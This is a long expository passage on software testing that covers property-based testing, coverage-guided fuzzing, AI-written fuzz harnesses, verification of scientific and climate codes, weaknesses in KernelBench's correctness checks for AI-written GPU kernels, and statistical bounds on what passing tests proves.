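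Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, avoids this problem by shrinking the sequence of random choices that produced the failing input, instead of editing the input directly (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*). Suppose a generator first chooses the number of towns, then the roads. Hypothesis can change the first choice from five to three and run the generator again, which builds a complete map with three towns. Every smaller input comes from the generator, so it obeys any rule that the generator enforces.

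Hypothesis is now the most widely used property-based testing library. In April 2026 its developers released the Hypothesis Corpus, a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 repositories. The tests run about 30 lines of the user's code on average, though some cover whole programs.

### Kinds of property

Programmers often test the same few kinds of property. The table gives a real bug that each kind exposed. The examples for invariants and inverse operations come from *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI agent wrote the tests. The others come from the testing company Antithesis, where the creator of Hypothesis now works.

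| Kind | What must hold | Bug |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Every output meets some condition | NumPy sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that has none |
| Round trip | Writing a value in some format and reading it back gives the same value | A decimal-number library mishandled zero in scientific notation |
| Inverse operations | One operation undoes another | A function for splitting a dictionary returned the first piece repeatedly, so joining the pieces did not restore it |
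| Idempotence | Doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once | Converting "ß" to title case gave "SS", and converting that gave "Ss" |
| Agreement with a simple model | A simpler program gives the same answer | A library for ordered data returned the wrong neighbouring entry once the collection was large enough |
| No crash | The program handles any input without crashing | A fraction library crashed on "0/0" instead of returning an error |

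Checking that a program agrees with a model is differential testing, with the model as the reference program. The example on Hypothesis's home page compares a programmer's sorting function with Python's built-in one.

Without a second sorting program to compare against, a tester can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. The order check alone would pass a program that always returns an empty list. The check on items is easy to get wrong. Maaz and colleagues gave their agent the example `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, but a set ignores repeated items, so a program that turned [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would pass both checks. The tester also has to count how often each item appears. For a list of whole numbers, only one output is in order and contains every number the right number of times, so the corrected properties are a full oracle.

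Properties of the route program vary in strength in the same way. One property is that the stated length must equal the total length of the roads on the route. On the map of P, Q and R, version A fails because it returns the route P–R–Q and 14 km, but those roads add up to 7 km. Version B returns the direct road and its correct length, 10 km, so it passes. It also passes on every other map, because it always adds up its route correctly.

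A second property can catch version B. The tester runs the program to get the shortest distance from the start to every town, and checks that the distance to the start is zero. For each road from a town X to a town Y, the distance to Y must not exceed the distance to X plus the length of the road, since a traveller could go to X and then take that road. From P, version B returns 3 km for R and 10 km for Q. The road from R to Q is 4 km long, so the distance to Q should be at most 7 km.

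If the tester also checks that every route follows real roads from the start to its destination, the two properties together are a full oracle. This check ensures that a route of the stated length exists. Applying the earlier property to each road of any other route in turn shows that the other route is no shorter. On a map of twenty towns with a road in each direction between every pair, the tester makes 380 comparisons instead of examining every route. Claessen and Hughes note that checking an answer often takes much less work than computing it.

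### Generators and wasted inputs

Many properties hold only under some condition, which programmers call a *precondition*. For example, inserting a number into a list must give an ordered list only if the original list was in order. The simplest way to test this is to generate random lists and discard the ones that are out of order. By default, QuickCheck tries at most 1,000 candidates, and in one example only 64 of them were usable.

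The inputs that pass the filter may also be too simple. When Claessen and Hughes looked at 100 ordered lists produced this way, 49 were empty and 32 had one item, so only 19 had more than one. A random list of n different numbers is in order with probability 1/n!, which is one half for two numbers, 1 in 120 for five and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. It is better to write a generator that produces only ordered lists.

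Claessen and Hughes had the same trouble with the larger program, which finds values for variables that make two expressions identical. In more than 95% of the usable tests, one of the expressions was a single variable, which can match almost anything. The program passed every test, but they did not consider it thoroughly tested. They wrote a generator that took one random expression and replaced parts of it with variables in two different ways. This produced pairs that could usually be matched, and the share of trivial cases fell to 20–25%.

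A generator can also make a fault impossible to find. If it gives every road the same length, the route with the fewest roads is always a shortest route. Version B is then correct on every generated map, so no property can expose its fault, regardless of the number of tests.

More inputs from the same generator may add little. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted small faults in 40 projects that use Hypothesis. On average, a property-based test found about 50 times as many of them as an ordinary unit test, which checks particular examples. When they varied the number of inputs, 76% of the faults that the property-based tests found turned up within the first 20 inputs.

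### Why programmers use or avoid properties

For *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (2024), Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues conducted 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial firm that uses property-based testing heavily. In ten of them, programmers reported bugs that their other tests had missed. Programmers also valued properties as documentation. Unlike a comment, which can fall out of date unnoticed, a property fails if the code stops satisfying it. In 18 interviews, programmers said properties helped with code review, partly because a reviewer can read a short property faster than thousands of lines of examples.

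The main difficulty was finding properties to test, which programmers in 16 interviews said slowed them down. It was hardest for code with hidden internal state or connections to large outside systems. Most programmers therefore used property-based testing where a property was easy to state. Comparison with a reference program came up in 17 interviews, round trips in 11, and checks for crashes or other severe failures in 7.

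Programmers also disliked writing generators and shrinking functions, which some called tedious. Many relied on a tool that derives a generator from the data's type, which is convenient but doesn't necessarily produce the important cases. One programmer published code with a bug that the property-based tests missed because their generator never produced the case the programmer had in mind. In 11 interviews, programmers admitted that they did not think hard enough about whether their tests were effective. Others planted bugs to see whether the tests would catch them, or looked through a sample of generated inputs.

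The interviewees were mostly experienced users who liked property-based testing. Goldstein and colleagues looked for critics and found only two, so the interviews are better evidence of the difficulties of using properties than of why most programmers never start.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Property-based tests at Jane Street usually had to finish within seconds, because programmers ran them whenever they changed the code. Fuzzers ran for hours or days, and someone once left one running on a spare server for a year and a half. A fuzzer can make good use of this time if it learns from earlier inputs. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer does so as follows:

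1. It starts with a few inputs, such as some small valid files.
2. It picks one and mutates it, for instance by changing, deleting or copying some of its bytes.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer saves it for further mutation. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and reports any input that makes the program crash.

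The BOB 2025 talk *Coverage-guided property-based testing* illustrates the advantage of coverage guidance with a program that fails only if its input starts with "bad!". The program checks one character at a time, and each character is a byte with 256 possible values. A tool that guesses all four at random needs about 4 billion tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves the first input that starts with "b", because it reaches the code that checks the second character. If the fuzzer then sets one randomly chosen byte of the four to a random value, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of putting an "a" second. At that rate, it needs about 4,000 tries to find all four characters.

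The fuzzer gets this help only because the program checks the characters separately. Version B of the route program gives no such clue, since it may run the same code on a map where it fails as on one where it succeeds. Higher coverage does not always lead to finding more bugs, so *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, evaluates them by how many planted faults they find. Coverage guidance can also help test properties. HypoFuzz applies it to tests programmers have already written with Hypothesis.

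### Sanitizers as oracles

Fuzzers find many of their bugs in C and C++, where a program can write outside the memory set aside for its data. Suppose the route program is written in C and has room for 100 towns. On a map of 101 towns, it may store the last one in another variable's memory. This sometimes crashes the program, but often the program keeps running and may even return the right answer.

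A *sanitizer* makes such errors visible. When the programmer turns on AddressSanitizer, for example, the compiler adds a check to each memory access and surrounds blocks of data with forbidden zones. The write for town 101 lands in a forbidden zone, so the program stops immediately and reports where the write happened. AddressSanitizer also detects when a program uses memory it has already released, and LeakSanitizer detects memory the program never releases.

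A sanitizer is an implicit oracle because it needs no specification of the route program. It also detects errors that would not otherwise cause a crash.

In 2016, Google started a free service that combines fuzzers and sanitizers to test open-source software. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the service's false-alarm rate near zero. Since July 2026, the service has also offered some projects patches written by an AI agent, which must show that each patch stops the crash without breaking existing tests.

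### Fuzzing harnesses written by AI

A fuzzer produces bytes, but testing a software library requires calling its functions. Someone has to write a *harness*, a small program that turns the bytes into valid arguments and calls the functions in a sensible order. For the route program, a harness might read the first byte as the number of towns and the rest as roads. The harness determines which code the fuzzer can test, much as a generator does in property-based testing.

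In 2023, Google began using language models to write harnesses. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that these harnesses found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One had probably been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two decades, and the existing harnesses could not have reached it. Another was in a function in the cJSON library that a human-written harness already tested.

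Harnesses can also cause false alarms. If a harness calls a function before setting up the data it needs, the function may crash even though the library is correct. The sanitizer correctly reports a memory error, but the mistake is in the harness. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes an AI system, HarnessAgent, whose harnesses produced 15 true positives and 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes came from calling internal functions in the wrong state or with invalid arguments.

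*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes QuartetFuzz, a system designed to catch these mistakes before fuzzing begins. An AI agent studies how the library's functions should be used, writes a harness, and then constructs inputs meant to break the harness. These checks stopped 44 crashes caused by generated harnesses from becoming bug reports. The researchers sent 42 reports to 23 projects, whose developers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected 2.

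People make the same mistakes when they write harnesses. Sheng and colleagues used their system to check 586 harnesses in use on OSS-Fuzz and found 53 faults, 45 of which maintainers confirmed. Repairing the faults exposed two library bugs, including one that had been in OpenSSL for more than 25 years. Yet when the researchers offered AI-written harnesses to the maintainers of 50 projects, 58% never replied. Those who did worried most about false alarms, because they had received many from earlier tools.

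False alarms may be easier to avoid in Java, where an unhandled error stops the program with an *exception*. In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026), AI-written harnesses triggered 14 crashes in 12 hours. All 14 were genuine, though they came from three bugs.

Language models can also look for bugs by reading code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an AI agent that reads each day's changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli filed 178 reports labelled as vulnerabilities and BigSleep filed 95. After excluding duplicates, intended behaviour and reports that led to no fix, Groß counted 37 for Fuzzilli and 45 for BigSleep. Only about 25% of these bugs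 were found by both systems, although separate experiments suggested that both methods could have found roughly 60%. Even on the higher estimate, many of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one method.

### Errors that no crash reveals

Fuzzing with sanitizers cannot detect a wrong answer that the program computes without breaking any rule of the language. NumPy's negative samples and the repeated piece of a dictionary did not cause a crash, and versions A and B of the route program do not crash either.

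A tester can expose some of these errors by adding a property to the harness. For instance, the harness could add up the lengths of the roads on the returned route and crash if the total differs from the stated length. A fuzzer would then report a failure in version A almost immediately, but it could run version B for a year and a half without finding anything wrong.

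## How is scientific software tested when nobody knows the right number?

The route program's answer is exact. Programs that simulate the weather, an epidemic or the air around a wing rarely return exactly the right number, even when they contain no mistakes. Weyuker names three sources of error in their results:

- *The mathematical model.* An epidemic model may assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is false.
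- *The program.* It may not solve the model's equations correctly.
- *The machine's arithmetic.* Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they have to round.

A tester is looking for mistakes in the program, but the output reflects all three errors. If an epidemic forecast turns out wrong, the programmer may have made a mistake, or the program may correctly implement a bad model.

### Tolerances

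Many programs store fractional numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. In this format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format can't hold the last digit of 100,000,001. A program that subtracts first gets the right answer, 1. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different totals.

For this reason, testers accept any output within some *tolerance* of the expected value. If r is the reference value and p is the program's output, a common rule is to accept p when

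|p − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

Here a is the absolute tolerance and b is the relative tolerance. The relative part allows larger errors in larger numbers. The absolute part is needed when r is close to zero, where the relative part allows almost no error.

A tolerance that is too loose misses faults, and one that is too tight raises false alarms about programs that merely round differently. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, a program that always returns zero will pass when the right answer is 0.001. The expected rounding error depends on the calculation. In a sum of N numbers, rounding errors partly cancel, so the total error typically grows in proportion to √N. For a million 32-bit numbers, the error is about 1,000 times that of a single rounding, or roughly one part in 10,000. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) uses this rule to set the tolerance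 for sums.

### Special cases and conservation laws

Testers can run scientific software on cases where they do know the answer. Nobody knows in advance how many people an epidemic will infect, but if nobody is infected at the start and nobody arrives from outside, a correct program must predict no infections. Some equations also have exact solutions in simple cases, which a tester can compare with the program's output. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020), which concerns simulations of very fast gas flows, warns that cases with exact solutions cover only a small part of what engineers need the program for.

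A conservation law can be checked on every run. In a simple epidemic model, everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered, and nobody is born, dies or moves away, so the three groups must always add up to the whole population, within rounding error. If the program adds new cases to the infected group but forgets to subtract them from the susceptible group, the total grows and the check fails. The check would miss an infection rate set to half the correct value, because the total would stay the same.

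Metamorphic relations, which compare the outputs of related runs, can miss a wrong infection rate in an epidemic model. If infection depends only on the proportion of people who are infected, doubling all three groups at the start should double them on every later day, even when the rate is wrong. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) describes a relation for ocean simulations in which turning the whole map by 90° should turn the result by 90° and change nothing else. A mistake that affects only north–south currents would break this rule. Another check in the same talk attaches physical units to the quantities in the code, which can expose a line that adds a speed to a temperature.

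### How fast errors shrink

Many numerical methods approach the right answer gradually, at a mathematically predictable rate. A faulty program often approaches it more slowly than predicted, so measuring the rate can reveal a mistake that checking the result against a tolerance would miss.

One use of this is to check a derivative, the rate at which a function f changes. Programmers often write the code for f and its derivative f′ separately, and the two may not match. By Taylor's theorem, f(x + h) equals f(x) + h × f′(x) plus a remainder that is roughly proportional to h² when h is small. Halving h should therefore cut the remainder to about a quarter. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the correct derivative is 3. The table compares it with a faulty program that returns 2:

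| h | Remainder with 3 | Remainder with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0310 | 0.1310 |
| 0.05 | 0.0076 | 0.0576 |
| 0.025 | 0.0019 | 0.0269 |

The first remainder falls by a factor of about four each time, and the second by only a little more than two. If h is too small, f(x + h) and f(x) agree in nearly all their digits and rounding error outweighs the difference.

Newton's method, which solves an equation f(x) = 0 by replacing a guess x with x − f(x)/f′(x), allows a similar check. Close to the solution, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. For x² = 2, starting from 1.5, the errors are about 0.09, 0.002, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻¹². If the code mistakenly uses 3x as the derivative instead of 2x, each step reduces the error by a factor of only about three. The program still reaches √2, so a check on the final answer would pass. But correct code can also converge slowly. For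 x² = 0, it only halves the error at each step, because the derivative is zero at the solution.

### Manufactured solutions

A tester needs a problem with a known answer to measure an error, but nobody has one for most equations of practical interest. In the *method of manufactured solutions*, the tester chooses an answer first and then derives a problem that has it.

Suppose a program solves the equation u″(x) = f(x) for x between 0 and 1, where u is zero at both ends. (u″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends.) The tester proceeds as follows:

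1. Choose an answer that is zero at both ends, such as u(x) = sin(πx), with angles in radians.
2. Differentiate it twice, which gives u″(x) = −π² sin(πx).
3. Give the program f(x) = −π² sin(πx), and compare its output with sin(πx).

The program works on a grid of points spaced h apart. At each point, it replaces u″(x) with (u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h))/h². The error in this approximation is roughly proportional to h², so halving h should cut the error in the answer to about a quarter. With h = 1/2, the only unknown is the value in the middle, and the equation becomes −8u = −π². The program returns π²/8, or about 1.234. The right answer is sin(π/2) = 1, so the error is about 0.234.

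Now suppose a faulty version makes an off-by-one mistake and puts the right-hand end one grid point too far out, at 1 + h. The errors in the middle are:

| Grid spacing | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.2337 | 0.6449 |
| 1/4 | 0.0530 | 0.3509 |
| 1/8 | 0.0130 | 0.1852 |
| 1/16 | 0.0032 | 0.0953 |

The correct program's error falls by factors of 4.4, 4.1 and 4.0, while the faulty program's error only about halves each time. With a spacing of 1/1024, the faulty program's error would be about 0.0015, which would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01.

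In this example f was already part of the equation. In general, substituting the chosen function into the equation leaves a remainder. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which describes a system that generates simulation code automatically, subtracts this remainder as an extra term, which makes the chosen function an exact solution. The tests covered six approximations, whose errors should shrink in proportion to powers of the grid spacing, from the second to the twelfth. The results supported the code, except for an anomaly at the twelfth power, where the error had probably reached the limit of the machine's precision.

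*A High Order Stabilized Solver for the Volume Averaged Navier-Stokes Equations* (2022) points out that the chosen solution does not have to be physically realistic. It does have to be complex enough to test the whole program. If the tester chose a straight line for the equation above, f would be zero everywhere, and a program that doubled f by mistake would pass. Even a good choice tests only the program, not the model. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), about a toolkit for simulating plasmas, calls the method a purely mathematical exercise that does not test whether the equations explain experiments.

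### Hatton's seismic comparison

In the early 1990s, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts measured how much the outputs of commercial scientific programs differed. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes their comparison of nine packages for processing seismic data, the echoes that oil companies use to map underground rock. Rival companies had developed the packages independently and in secret. Each had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment probably used about 150,000.

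All nine packages processed the same data, and a 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting. The main sequence had 14 steps with published algorithms, and Hatton compared the results after each one. After the first step, which only converted the data to a different number format, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, the limit of their arithmetic, apart from two small errors that the comparison exposed. By the end, agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one or two. In a later paper, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton writes that geologists need three significant figures to position a gas well reliably.

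Hatton blames faults in the programs for the disagreement. Several packages shifted the data by one or two time steps, a typical off-by-one mistake. When Hatton reported discrepancies to developers, they found a fault in every case, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. Rounding was not the main cause, because a single package's results agreed to four figures on different computers. Differences in specification could explain only part of the disagreement, which was two to seven times worse for steps the companies defined in their own ways but already severe for the published algorithms. According to the abstract of Hatton and Roberts's original paper, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

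Different packages strayed furthest at different steps, so no single package explained the disagreement. Correcting faults brought the results closer together, but Hatton notes that nobody could say what they were converging to. The rock was underground, and drilling to check the results would have disturbed it.

### Ensemble tests for climate models

Climate modellers often need to check a new version of a program against an old one, for example after moving it to another computer. A model gives identical output every time it starts from the same conditions on the same machine, but a new machine or compiler may round numbers differently. Because the weather is chaotic, these tiny differences grow until the two versions predict different weather on any given day. A test that compares individual numbers within a tolerance would then reject a correct program.

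*Ensemble consistency testing* compares the old and new versions of a program statistically instead. The tester runs the old version many times from very slightly different starting conditions and measures how much the results vary. The new version passes if its results fit within that variation. *HECT* (2020) describes the test for the Community Earth System Model, a widely used climate model. This test averages each variable over the globe at the end of the run, combines the averages into 50 scores, and uses those scores to decide whether the new version passes. According to *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018), the test helped check the model when it was moved from the Yellowstone supercomputer to its successor, Cheyenne.

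*HECT* notes that the test may miss changes that alter the climate, partly because averaging loses information. For instance, if a fault warmed one region and cooled another by the same amount, the global average would not move. A more basic limit is that the test uses the old version as its oracle. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) explains that the test determines whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones, not whether they are correct. The test also cannot judge a change that is supposed to alter the results, such as adding a new physical process.

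Researchers have used the same idea on code written by AI. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an agent translated NICAM, a model of the atmosphere, from Fortran to C++. Unit tests compared each translated routine with recorded outputs from the original. The researchers then ran both versions as ensembles for ten simulated days, outside the agent's loop of writing and testing. They expressed each result x as z = (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the Fortran runs. A match would be good evidence that the versions agree on the measured quantities over ten days, but a slow drift in the simulated climate could take much longer to appear.

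### How KernelBench checks AI-written GPU kernels

A *GPU kernel* is a program that runs as many parallel copies on a graphics processor. Kernels do most of the arithmetic in AI models, so faster ones save time and money. KernelBench, released in 2025, tests how well language models can write kernels. In each of its 250 problems, the model gets a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster replacement.

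KernelBench checks new kernels by differential testing. It runs the reference and the new kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size, and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance, which varies between versions. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, audited a check that allows 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) quotes code that allows 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

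Audits found weaknesses in the test inputs, sizes and tolerance. The standard random inputs all lie between 0 and 1. A common operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a kernel that skips it gives the right output on every such input. Using more random inputs barely helped when Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 838 AI-written kernels in *KernelMutate*. Five random inputs exposed failures in 177 kernels, 32 random inputs in 179, and inputs chosen to include zeros and extreme values in 309.

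Testing on only one data size hides faults because kernels usually process data in blocks. If the data fills every block exactly, a fault in the code for partly filled blocks has no effect. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted such a fault in a kernel, which passed all ten tests on regular sizes but failed six of ten on awkward ones. Sarkar also reported that an ordinary benchmark check accepted all nine faulty kernels in the study. But when Li and colleagues adapted a simple five-input check to these nine kernels and one more, it caught all ten, so Sarkar's result depends heavily on how the check is set up.

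The tolerance is too loose for softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem uses lists of 393,216 numbers, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns only zeros passes with a tolerance of 0.01 and would pass even at 0.0001.

To measure these weaknesses, Du and colleagues planted thousands of small faults in correct kernels. They kept the 7,384 for which they had found an input that exposed the fault. KernelBench's five inputs missed 16.9% of them, but the rate varied greatly:

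| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Subtracting instead of adding | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swapping rows and columns | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Breaking a tie the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping the end of the data | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Not waiting for other threads to finish | 27.8% |
| Precision | Keeping a running total in 16 bits | 78.6% |

### How many accepted kernels are wrong?

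Whether a replacement kernel counts as correct depends on what it has to do. Shah and Shrestha examined 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had already accepted. They used some checks that need no tolerance, such as running a kernel five times and requiring identical output, and 1,043 kernels (39.5%) failed at least one of these. Of those, 868 mishandled inputs containing infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of calculations such as 0/0), typically by returning an ordinary number where the reference did not. This can hide an error while an AI model is being trained, but the kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. Without the infinity and NaN check, the failure rate was 8.7%.

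Li and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Of their 838 kernels, 548 passed tests on five random inputs. Wider tests found discrepancies on 32-bit numbers in 136 of these, or about a quarter. Another 362 failed only on 16-bit numbers, nearly always because they would not run, and in most cases nobody had established that they were supposed to support 16-bit numbers. Some of the 136 discrepancies may also be deliberate choices rather than mistakes. One kernel added 10⁻¹² before a division, which prevents division by zero but makes the result differ from the reference on extremely small inputs.

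Zhu and colleagues (2025) audited KernelBench using tests written by a language model and estimated that it overstated correctness on its simplest problems by 31%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *KernelBench-Verified* and propose a stricter check.

### Repairing the tests

Zhang and colleagues run each kernel on four versions of the input: the original, one three times as large, one a hundred times smaller, and one with the signs reversed. Reversing the signs exposes a missing ReLU. The larger inputs exposed a flaw in a kernel by GPT-5.5, which calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but it can lose most of its accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 on the larger ones.

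Some mistakes still pass all four versions. One kernel had to combine a table of 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns with a list of 32,768 numbers and return an average. It matched the list to the rows instead of the columns, but the average barely changed because all the values were random. The new check also keeps the sizes fixed, since Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to write a faster kernel for one size. Du and colleagues object that this prevents the check from detecting many boundary and indexing faults. They calculate that the new check raises the share of faults detected by 8.5 percentage points over the original, with 4.0 points from the extra inputs and 4.5 from lowering the tolerance to 0.001.

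When the tolerance was lowered further, to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's success rate on the simplest problems fell from 99% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to legitimate rounding in large sums. Shah and Shrestha describe another study, by Sarkar, in which fitting a tolerance to each operation raised the detection rate from 73.2% to 82.4% but also raised false alarms on correct kernels from 0 to 20 out of 1,882.

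Harsher inputs can cause false alarms too. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the rounding errors are large relative to the total. In a sum of 4,096 terms, multiplying such inputs by 300 made a correct kernel fail. Du and colleagues also reconstructed Sarkar's fuzzer from its description, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They therefore try each input on a correct kernel first, and discard the input if that kernel fails.

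They chose two of the remaining inputs for each problem. These detected 98.0% of the planted faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five inputs. Testing inputs on the same faults used to choose them inflates the detection rate, so they also chose inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half. Two inputs detected 94.8% of the faults in that second half.

Better inputs would not be enough to fix the tests for two of KernelBench's problems. Du and colleagues ran the reference programs in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the results differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance, by as much as 0.74 on one problem. The 32-bit reference program would fail its own test if it were checked against the 64-bit results, so the test cannot fairly judge any other 32-bit kernel.

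## How much does a pass prove?

KernelBench accepts a kernel after five random tests, while other testers run millions. If a program passes every test, we can use statistics to put an upper bound on its failure rate, but only under two conditions that testers often violate.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of inputs. A random test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier the program would have to be. To find the failure rate at which a clean run has only a 5% chance, the tester solves

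(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If n tests all pass, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After one million passes, the limit is about three failures per million inputs. The approximation is poor when n is very small, but the exact equation still holds. For five tests it gives a limit of 45%, because a kernel that fails on 45% of random inputs still has a 5% chance of passing all five.

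"95% confidence" means that a program with a failure rate above the limit would have had at least a 95% chance of failing one or more tests. Passing all 200 random tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment gives a limit of 1.5%. Their worst program, which failed on just under 1% of inputs, had about a 14% chance of passing all 200.

The rule depends on two conditions:

1. *The test inputs come up as often as they do in actual use.* If the tester draws a million trips between neighbouring towns, version B of the route program, which minimises the number of roads, may pass them all, but this says little about how it will serve a lorry driver crossing the country.
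2. *The oracle notices every failure.* If it notices only a fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). An oracle that notices one failure in ten needs ten times as many tests. If the tester checks only that tripling every road triples the answer, d is zero for version A, and a million passes put no limit on its failure rate.

### Very low failure rates

Some software must fail far less often than three times in a million. Engineers have asked for aircraft control systems that fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to establish this.

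*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) works through a slightly easier target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails once every ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Even then, one failure would be too little data to reliably tell a system that meets the target from one that fails ten times as often.

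Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first, a *reliability growth model*, extrapolates from the failure rates of a program's earlier versions. Without it, the count of passed tests would start again from zero after each repair, because a repaired program is strictly a new program. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after five repairs. If this trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion hours after about 17 repairs, assuming it handled one input a minute. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 22 billion tests, or 42 years at a thousand times normal speed.

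The second shortcut is to let three programs vote. If each runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, the chance of a wrong majority in any hour is about one in 100 million, provided their failures are independent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Separately written programs often share faults, so the tester has to measure how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

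Faster computers have weakened part of this argument. A small program that runs in a microsecond could be tested 22 billion times in about six hours if an automatic oracle judged the outputs. Testing control software is harder to speed up. The software's behaviour can depend on what has happened since take-off, so a single test may have to simulate a whole flight. The first condition is also much harder to meet at such low rates, because the tester would need to know the frequency of situations that pilots have never recorded.

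### Faults that random inputs never reach

Someone could alter the route program to return a wrong length whenever the first road's length, stored as a 64-bit number, equals one secret value. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 18 billion billion, so a million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including the secret one. At a million tests a second, finding it would take about 585,000 years on average.

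The 3/n rule still holds here. The failure rate on random inputs is tiny, and ordinary users may never notice a failure. But an attacker who knows the value can use it every time, which breaks the first condition. Coverage guidance would not help if the program compared all 64 bits in one step, because a near miss runs the same code as any other wrong guess. Some fuzzers get around this by recording the values a program compares its input with and then trying them. An attacker can defeat that too by having the program scramble the input before the comparison.

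A tester may also be unable to reach accidental faults. A fuzzer that has run for months and stopped finding bugs has reached *saturation*. This may mean that few bugs remain, or just that the inputs its generator can produce trigger few of the remaining bugs. The 3/n rule applies only to those inputs.

After years of testing and repairs, Csmith had largely stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM. Orion, which altered Csmith's programs, and YARPGen, which generated a different kind, then each found more than 140. By 2026 YARPGen also seemed to be reaching its limit for finding crashes, since it found none where FeatureFuzz found many. When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, changing the generator may therefore be more useful than running the same one for longer.

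### Planting faults to measure the tests

A tester can measure how sensitive a set of tests is by planting faults in the program. In *mutation analysis*, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed in 1978, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. It runs the tests on each copy, called a *mutant*, and counts how many mutants fail at least one test. Du and colleagues used this method to measure how many faults KernelBench's five inputs miss.

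The table applies three checks to four changed versions of the route program, using many random maps of five towns with roads in both directions between every pair:

| Change | Stated length matches the route | Tripling | Comparison with exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the length (version A) | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Minimises the number of roads (version B) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
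| Ignores the last road on the list | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Picks the last of several tied routes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

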